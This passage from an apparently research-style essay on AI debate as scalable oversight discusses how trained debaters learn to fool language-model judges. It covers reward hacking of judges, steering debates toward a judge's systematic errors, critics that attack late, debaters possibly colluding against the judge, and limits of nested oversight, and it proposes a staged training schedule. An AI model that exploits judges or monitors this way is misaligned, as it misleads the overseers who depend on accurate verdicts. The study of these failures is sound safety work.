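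One comparison counts against the gap explanation. The 3B Qwen judge was about six times the size of the 0.5B model, and the 7B judge was about five times the size of the 1.5B model. If the gap determined how quickly a judge reached the 30% mark, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge, but it got there 2.6 times sooner.

Wang had only twelve combinations, too few to formally separate the two explanations. In eleven, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. The twelfth, with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, showed no sign of a gap effect, but that judge came from a different model generation and solved problems about as well as the model it judged. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge sped up hacking, which fits either explanation because a weaker judge is also further behind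 the debaters.

When the reward came from a judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Rewards based on an answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model did not clearly improve with the answer key, but its accuracy was 32% after 150 steps, so the judges' rewards caused the collapses in the table.

The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent, ordinary solutions with one mistake. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. A critic could have pointed out the mistake in one sentence, which is another reason to include a critic from the first stage. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so a judge that could work through the sum might have caught the mistake without a critic.

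### People, models and panels of judges

A better judge need not be a larger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged more accurately after debate, even though they knew less about the topics than most of the AI judges. Results were mixed even among strong AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 78.9% after it, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

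The paper suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The experimenters instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general view of each topic. Debate strengthened whichever view Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the view was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy when starting from a false view rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were told both to argue from their assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so some of them may have been following instructions.

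The experimenters also tried panels of judges. When human judges decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest for human judges. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

AI panels gained much less. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could easily be chance, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus through discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions without that requirement, judges in the minority gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time when they were right, but only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong.

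By contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from several companies' models. These judges also had different personas, with details such as demographic background, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

Human judges were also more accurate when they were confident. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A designer could therefore give more weight to confident verdicts, but the debaters in this experiment were not trained. Debaters trained with larger rewards for confident verdicts would have a reason to make judges confident, whether or not the judges were right.

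### Errors that debaters can look for

Voting works best when judges make unrelated mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge. On questions where three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, which are errors that always point the same way. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of such errors in people. Lechner and colleagues' bound implies that even a few wrong verdicts can do lasting damage.

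A judge's average error rate can hide this danger. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally get from those they get at the end of a debate between trained debaters. A judge may be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but debaters can steer the debate towards the other 1%.

A judge with a fixed average error rate can become much less reliable as debates get deeper, because debaters can steer toward more possible final questions. Suppose an honest proposer defends a true claim by splitting it in two at each level, and a dishonest critic chooses which half to dispute. After three levels, the critic can bring the debate to any of eight final questions. If the judge systematically gets 1% of such questions wrong, and the errors fall independently, there is about an 8% chance that it gets at least one of the eight wrong. After seven levels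 there are 128 possible final questions, and the chance rises to 72%. If such a question exists and the critic has learned where the judge goes wrong, the critic can defeat the true claim by steering the debate there.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, so adding jurors doesn't help. The results from the panels of identical Claude judges fit this prediction. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that designers should care about the worst claim a debater can steer towards, whereas the panel experiments measured average accuracy on fixed claims.

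### Letting each generation judge the next

A designer could also try to keep the judge from falling behind the debaters. In nested oversight, a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted judge of an even stronger one. Kenton and colleagues think developers could naturally do this by using the previous generation of a model to train the next.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often nested oversight would succeed, using Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

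In the study, every model had a general rating, taken from a public site where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings for overseeing and for resisting oversight. In debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at beating the judge as debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth neither skill changed much with general capability.

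When oversight passes through several generations of models, every step has to succeed. Suppose the new model's general rating is 400 points above the judge's, that skill at both roles rises one point for every point of general ability, and that the two are evenly matched in a direct contest, so direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With one generation in between, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three generations in between, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

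Engels and colleagues estimate that when the general Elo gap between the overseer and the system it oversees is 400 points, nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time with debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time with the other three games they tested. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Even the rate for debate is far too low for training powerful systems.

Their formula also implies that intermediate generations wouldn't help if debaters' skill stayed completely flat as general ability rose. The first judge would face an equally difficult opponent however small the step up in general ability, and every later step would add another chance of failure. But the flat line comes from models that had not been trained to win debates. The critics in the runs of Wells and colleagues became much harder for the judge to resist within 100 training steps, so a general rating may be a poor guide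 to how dangerous a trained debater is. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, and acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### A longer debate or a better judge?

When verdicts start getting worse, the designer can lengthen the debate or upgrade the judge. Lengthening helps if the judge would decide correctly after hearing a reply that the current format leaves out. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer used a third turn to answer the critic's bluffs, which is probably why the extra turn partly made up for a weaker judge. The four-turn debates of Wells and colleagues also included a rebuttal, but then gave the critic another turn that nobody could answer. Extra turns also don't correct the judge's errors, and they give debaters more ways to trigger them.

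The evidence for improving the judge is more consistent. Wells and colleagues' stronger judge got worse more slowly, and Wang's more capable judges were generally fooled less by the end, but neither upgrade stopped the hacking. Upgrading the judge can also make the debate redundant, since Elasky and colleagues found that critics added little once the judge was as strong as the debaters.

Replacing the judge may at least stop some old tricks from working. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled various Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had hardly any effect, while those that had fooled the stronger ones partly worked. Mistakes that get past a good judge may be harder for any judge to see. Debaters trained against a weak judge may therefore lose much of their advantage when a better one replaces it, but training against the better judge will then teach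 them subtler tricks that are more likely to survive the next upgrade.

People must also be able to trust the upgraded judge. Wells and colleagues expect that AI companies may want to use their most capable models as judges. They note that people can check and train such a judge only on questions they can judge themselves. Beyond those questions, the designer has to hope that the judge remains reliable. A longer debate avoids this problem only if it ends in a question that people can answer.

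Kenton and colleagues come closest to comparing the two responses, a longer debate and a better judge. In their setting, adding a third turn improved the proposer's accuracy almost as much as using the better judge. They suspect that how fast the judge deteriorates matters more than how good it is at the start. To choose between the two responses, a designer could take debates that ended in a wrong verdict and show the same judge an honest reply to the last statement. If the judge then corrects its verdict, the debate was too short. If the judge still gets it wrong despite a clear correction, more turns are unlikely to help.

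## How would a staged schedule be built and tested?

A designer who finds that debates are too short can add turns at the end, such as a rebuttal after the answer and critique. The designer can also add levels at the top, so that debaters who have argued about claims the judge can check move on to larger claims that break down into those.

### Adding at the end or at the top

When turns are added to the end of a debate, the proposer still opens by answering a question and the critic still attacks the answer. But the verdict now comes later, which changes how effective those moves are. A critique that used to win because it went unanswered may lose once the proposer can reply, so the critic has to relearn a turn it had already mastered.

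Adding splits at the start of a debate leaves its ending unchanged. If two debaters have practised the prime-counting debate on ranges of 16 numbers and move on to ranges of 32, one split brings them back to a debate about 16 numbers. The rules and the judge's final check are the same there, so the strategies that won before still win. Only the first split is new, so it is easier to learn, as in the five-move example.

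Adding levels works only for questions that split into smaller claims of a similar kind. Counts and sums split this way, but a critique of a whole computer program may not. The early stage also has to cover the small claims that later debates could reach. If debaters practise only on the numbers from 1 to 16, they can memorise the six primes in that range, which won't help when a longer debate ends on the numbers from 40,001 to 40,016.

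### How amplification built up from small questions

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used iterated amplification to train models to answer simple questions first and then harder ones. In amplification, a person answers a question by combining the model's answers to subquestions, and the model learns to give the person's answer directly. At first the model's answers are random, so the person can answer only the simplest questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones.

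They tried this on five artificial tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one task, which works much like prime counting, the model has to add up a function's values over all strings of six 0s and 1s that fit a pattern with blanks. The program fills the first blank with a 0, then with a 1, and adds the two totals. With six blanks, there are 64 strings and six levels of splitting. The program had to demonstrate the splitting about 10,000 times, whereas learning such tasks from correct answers alone took tens of millions of examples.

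The experiment used a curriculum in which task size rose from 8 to 64, increasing whenever the model matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Half the questions were of the current size, and the rest ranged from 8 up to that size. Accuracy on the hardest questions fell after each increase and then recovered, so a drop just after lengthening debates is not in itself a reason to shorten them again.

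Christiano and colleagues needed the curriculum even without amplification, when they trained models directly on correct answers, because the tasks otherwise took too long to learn. For these tasks, starting small helped with learning itself and did not just make up for poor feedback. Their curriculum is a closer precedent for deepening debates than the web agents are, because its large questions are built from the small ones.

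Debate differs from amplification in ways that could help or hurt a staged schedule. Irving and colleagues note that amplification gives feedback on every step, while a debate gives one verdict on the whole game. Amplification also sends each subquestion to a separate copy of the model. In debate, the proposer answers the subquestions itself while defending its opening claim, so it has a reason to lie about them. On the other hand, an amplified answer is correct only if several subanswers are, and amplification lacks the critic that debate has to look for wrong ones.

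The 85% rule measures agreement with the combined answers, not with the truth. A designer can therefore apply it without an answer key, but a model that copied wrong answers would pass. The program returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues excluded question marks from the score because the model could easily learn to predict them without mastering the task. A designer of debates should probably also exclude answers of "I don't know" when deciding whether to advance.

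### A schedule in six steps

A schedule for debate could work as follows:

1. **Choose questions** that debates of the current length can settle. Spend about half the debates on this length and the rest on earlier, shorter ones.
2. **Train both roles.** In most debates the model plays against itself, and in some it plays against opponents saved from earlier stages. The prompt states the current length limit.
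3. **Pause and test** the model on new questions with known answers, at every length used so far and at the next one.
4. **Advance** if the model passes at every length so far and succeeds at the next length often enough to learn from it.
5. **Repeat the stage** with fresh questions if the model has not passed but is still improving.
6. **Step back** if the model has become worse at an earlier length. If only the next length is too hard, add a length in between.

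If the tests show that the judge is making the mistakes, the designer should deal with the judge before lengthening anything.

Step 1 reuses old questions but not old transcripts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers, then trained the stronger model on the critiques that helped. They collected new answers and critiques in every round of training because the updated model made different mistakes. Debaters also change as they train, so a critic trained on old debates would learn to find flaws the proposer no longer has.

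Designers have tried several parts of this schedule, though mostly on models that were not debating.

| Part of the schedule | With debaters | With other systems |
|---|---|---|
| One model trains in both roles | Kenton and colleagues | Go and chess programs |
| Opponents saved from earlier in training | Only to measure progress | First version of AlphaGo |
| Shorter tasks mixed in | None known | Christiano and colleagues |
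| Advancing on a score | None known | Christiano and colleagues |
| Advancing on a timetable | None known | Xi and colleagues, Shen and colleagues |
| Shortening again when needed | None known | Zhang and colleagues |
| Questions chosen by the length they need | Proposal | – |
| Testing at the next length before advancing | Proposal | – |

The adaptive rule of Zhang and colleagues, which is based on the length of recent successes, would need changes before it could set the length of a debate, because a debate with a fixed number of turns always runs to the end, whereas an agent stops when it finishes its task. Wins would vary in length only if debaters could resign, as Irving and colleagues propose. Even then, a win depends on the opponent and the judge, so a run of quick wins might mean only that the critic gives up too easily.

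Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule sets one limit for all tasks, so easy tasks get more turns than they need and hard ones may get too few. A debate designer who knows how deep each question goes can set a separate limit for each.

### Working the schedule on prime counting

Suppose the judge has the same abilities as in the earlier prime count, and both debaters can run a program that counts the primes in any range. The debaters have to learn to run the program at every split, keep track of their claims, and dispute the half whose count is wrong.

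The designer uses ranges of 16, 256 and 65,536 numbers, which take 4, 8 and 16 splits. The ranges are spread across the numbers up to about 17 million so that the debaters can't memorise the answers. The designer sets aside a quarter of these numbers for testing and keeps that quarter out of every training stage.

To set a pass mark, the designer can work backwards from the longest debates. Suppose the proposer gives a false total and, at every split, exactly one half is false. The critic exposes the lie only if it picks the false half every time. If it picks correctly with probability *p* at each split, it exposes *p*⁴ of lies in the first stage, which has four splits, and *p*¹⁶ in the last, which has 16. To expose 90% of lies in the last stage, *p* must be about 99.3%.

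| Numbers in the range | Splits | Turns | Lies exposed if *p* is 96% | Pass mark for 90% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 85% | 97.4% |
| 256 | 8 | 16 | 72% | 94.9% |
| 65,536 | 16 | 32 | 52% | 90.0% |

The pass mark is highest in the first stage because a critic that makes a few mistakes in four splits will make many more in sixteen. If the designer used the 85% rule from amplification, a critic could pass the first stage and still miss almost half of the lies in the last one. The designer also needs many test debates. With 100, the measured score could easily be off by 3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 97.4% and 94.9%. With 1,000, the margin is about 1 point.

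The designer should write the test's false totals, because a proposer that has become honest will supply few. Some totals should be too high and others too low, with the errors spread evenly over the range. Otherwise a critic could pass by always disputing the half with the larger count, which works well against proposers that exaggerate. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 16, this critic would have disputed Alice's correct count of 4 and ignored her false count of 3.

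The designer also needs to test the proposer. One way is to have it defend true totals against critics that dispute halves at random, and check that it gives the right counts at every split.

### A failure that testing ahead would catch

Suppose the critic learned in the first stage to count primes by hand instead of running the program. It can still do this with 256 numbers and picks the right half 99.5% of the time, so it exposes 96% of lies in the second stage and passes.

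In a range of 65,536, the first eight splits divide ranges larger than any the critic has seen. If these are too large to count by hand, the critic has to guess. All eight guesses are right in only one debate out of 256, so it exposes about 0.4% of lies. If the designer moved to this range anyway and the training algorithm compared sixteen attempts at each debate, all sixteen would fail in 94% of debates, and the critic would learn nothing from those.

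The designer can discover this by testing at the next length before training there. Because the designer knows the true counts, the test can also record the first split where the critic disputed a true half. In this example, nearly all of these mistakes would fall in the first eight splits, which would show that the critic has trouble with large ranges rather than with the length of the debate.

Adding a stage with 512 numbers fixes this. Only the first split is new, so a critic that guesses at that split still exposes 48% of lies, and almost every group of sixteen attempts includes some successes. Running the program now earns visibly more reward than guessing, so training should favour it. Going from 16 numbers to 65,536 one level at a time would take twelve steps. A designer could try larger steps first and switch to single levels when the test shows a problem.

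For most real questions, nobody can locate the first mistake this way. The example therefore shows how the schedule would work under good conditions, where the judge makes no errors and the honest side can check every claim.

### Deciding when to advance

The most direct test of whether debaters are ready for longer arguments is their accuracy on questions with known answers, and it should cover both the proposer's answers and the critic's objections. But a designer who wants to use debate on questions without known answers has to test it on substitutes, which may be easier to answer or easier to split into parts. For example, debaters who do well on mathematics and code may not be ready for longer arguments about research plans.

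Judge accuracy during a stage shows whether debaters have been learning to fool the judge. If accuracy is falling, the debaters would take those tricks into the next stage. Measuring accuracy also requires the true answers, but there may be warning signs without them. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the proposer learned to mislead it, and its checks became more superficial. But with the weakened judge, verdicts got shorter in every format, including the three-turn debates that held up best. So shrinking verdicts are a reason to examine some transcripts, but they don't show that the judge is failing.

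Win rates between checkpoints show whether either role is still improving, and they can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The designer should wait until both roles level off before lengthening debates. In the two-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues, the critic levelled off first, so lengthening debates at that point would have ended the stage while the proposer was still improving. But a later checkpoint can beat an earlier one by arguing better or by fooling the judge better, and win rates don't distinguish between the two.

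A shrinking training signal may also mean that debaters have learned all they can from a stage. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes training a model to revise its answers after reading other attempts at the same problem. Most of this training happened early. As the model improved, more of its responses to a problem earned the same reward, which gave it nothing to learn from. In a debate, though, all attempts can also earn the same reward because they all fail or because the judge accepts everything, so the designer should check the cause before moving to the next stage.

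If the judge still changes sides at the last turn, the designer learns more about the question than about the debaters' skill, and can move that question to a later stage. But the back-stabbing critics that Wells and colleagues describe would also make the judge change sides late, and more turns would only have let them delay the attack. A verdict that stays the same from turn to turn can also be wrong.

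When true answers are unavailable, all of these measures can look good even as the debaters move away from the truth together. A cautious designer would therefore move to longer debates only after a good result on questions with known answers that resemble the real questions as closely as possible. Poor results on the measures that don't require known answers are better used as reasons to delay that move.

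### Training a critic in two stages

Staged training has had modest success with critics, although the stages changed the reward rather than the length. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to help another model, the actor, with mathematics problems. The actor answers, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. There is no judge or contest, and every reward depends on the correct answers to the problems.

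Critics rewarded only for what happened to the actor's answers went wrong in one of two ways. Some became too cautious and left wrong answers alone. Others pushed for changes too readily, which corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled some right ones. None of these critics became good at telling right answers from wrong ones in general.

*Critique-RL* therefore splits training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward for correctly judging whether the actor's first answer is right. In the second, it gets a reward when the revised answer is right, plus a smaller one for still judging the first answer correctly. A penalty also keeps it from moving too far from where it was at the end of the first stage.

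The next table shows results, in percent, for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems. Without a critic, the actor got 36.9% right on MATH and 50.0% on AQuA.

| Critic's training | MATH, revised answers right | MATH, critic's verdicts right | AQuA, revised answers right | AQuA, critic's verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
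| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Both, but nothing in the second to preserve the first skill | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |

Training in two stages beat the second stage alone by 1 point on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA. These gains are small, and the comparison may be uneven because each stage lasted 500 steps, so two stages allow twice as much training as one. Repeating both stages raised accuracy on MATH to 51.0%, but this also added training.

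The last row matters more for a debate schedule. When the second stage did nothing to preserve the skill learned in the first, the critic became worse at judging answers than it was after the first stage alone, by 1 point on MATH and 6.6 points on AQuA. This is a reason to keep testing and rewarding early skills after the debates get longer.

A similar first stage might suit debate, since the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to recognise wrong answers more easily than to convince the judge. A designer could train a critic to recognise errors on questions with known answers, then train it to argue before a judge, and then add turns. Nobody seems to have tried this order, and a critic that can recognise wrong answers may still attack correct ones if the judge rewards this.

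### The missing experiment

No published run appears to have lengthened debates during training. The closest comparison is between single-round and two-round debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. These were separate models, so the result can't show whether practice at one length helps at another.

It does suggest that debaters can learn something from a very short stage. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate after reading a single-round debate and after reading two consultants who had argued independently. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with the debaters than with almost all versions of the consultants. The debaters could not answer each other in a single round, so the benefit came from training to beat an opponent, not from rebuttals.

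A direct test of staging would compare four kinds of training:

- **Staged:** debates of 4 splits, then 8, then 16.
- **Fixed and long:** debates of 16 splits throughout.
- **Fixed and short:** debates of 4 splits throughout, on ranges of 16 numbers, so that the judge can always settle them.
- **Mixed:** all three lengths in random order.

Prime counting is a good place to start because the judge makes no mistakes, so any difference must come from what the debaters learn. A language model judge might do worse in longer debates, as the weaker judges did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and this would make well-trained debaters look bad in a long test.

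All four kinds of training should use the same amount of computing, rather than the same number of debates. Suppose the budget allows 1.6 million splits. The fixed-long run gets 100,000 debates of 16 splits, and the fixed-short run gets 400,000 of 4. A staged run that spends a third of the budget on each length gets about 133,000 debates of 4 splits, 67,000 of 8 and 33,000 of 16. If the timing of each stage depends on how training goes, the experimenters won't know these numbers beforehand. They should therefore do the staged run first, then give the mixed run exactly the same debates in random order, so that any difference in results comes from the order alone.

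The test should use debates longer than any the models trained on, such as ranges of 1,048,576 numbers, which take 20 splits. A critic that exposes 90% of lies in 16 splits would expose about 88% in 20 if it did equally well at the four extra splits. A much lower score would mean its skill had not carried over to longer debates. The experimenters should also test every model at 4, 8 and 16 splits to see whether training on long debates has made the models worse at short ones.

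Earlier experiments suggest that the longest tests need enough questions for a difference in scores to be meaningful, and that results may depend on the subject. *AgentGym-RL* reports that its staged agent solved 33% of the deepest tasks in a crafting game, which was one task out of three, while the agent trained without stages solved none. Shen and colleagues found that a long limit helped agents on a content-management site that needed exploration but made little difference on a simpler forum site.

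Each kind of training also needs its own settings. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep debate training stable. If experimenters adjusted such settings only for the staged run, it could do better for reasons unrelated to staging. They should also repeat each run several times. At the scale of the runs by Wells and colleagues, five runs of each kind would cost about $5,000.

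A second experiment could lengthen debates at the end instead of the top. The debates would be about programming problems with hidden tests, and a language model would judge them. They would grow from two turns to four and then six, with a final test at eight. The number of turns would always be even so that the critic has the last word, and the word limits would stay the same. The experimenters could show the test debates to both the judge used in training and a stronger one, to separate the debaters' failures from the judge's.

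The comparison with mixed training would be the most useful in practice. If the staged runs do better on the longest debates, the order matters, and designers have a reason to develop reliable tests for when to lengthen debates. If the mixed runs do just as well, designers can skip those tests and include short debates throughout training. If fixed-long training does best with the same amount of computing, short debates waste computing, at least on questions where the judge is always right.
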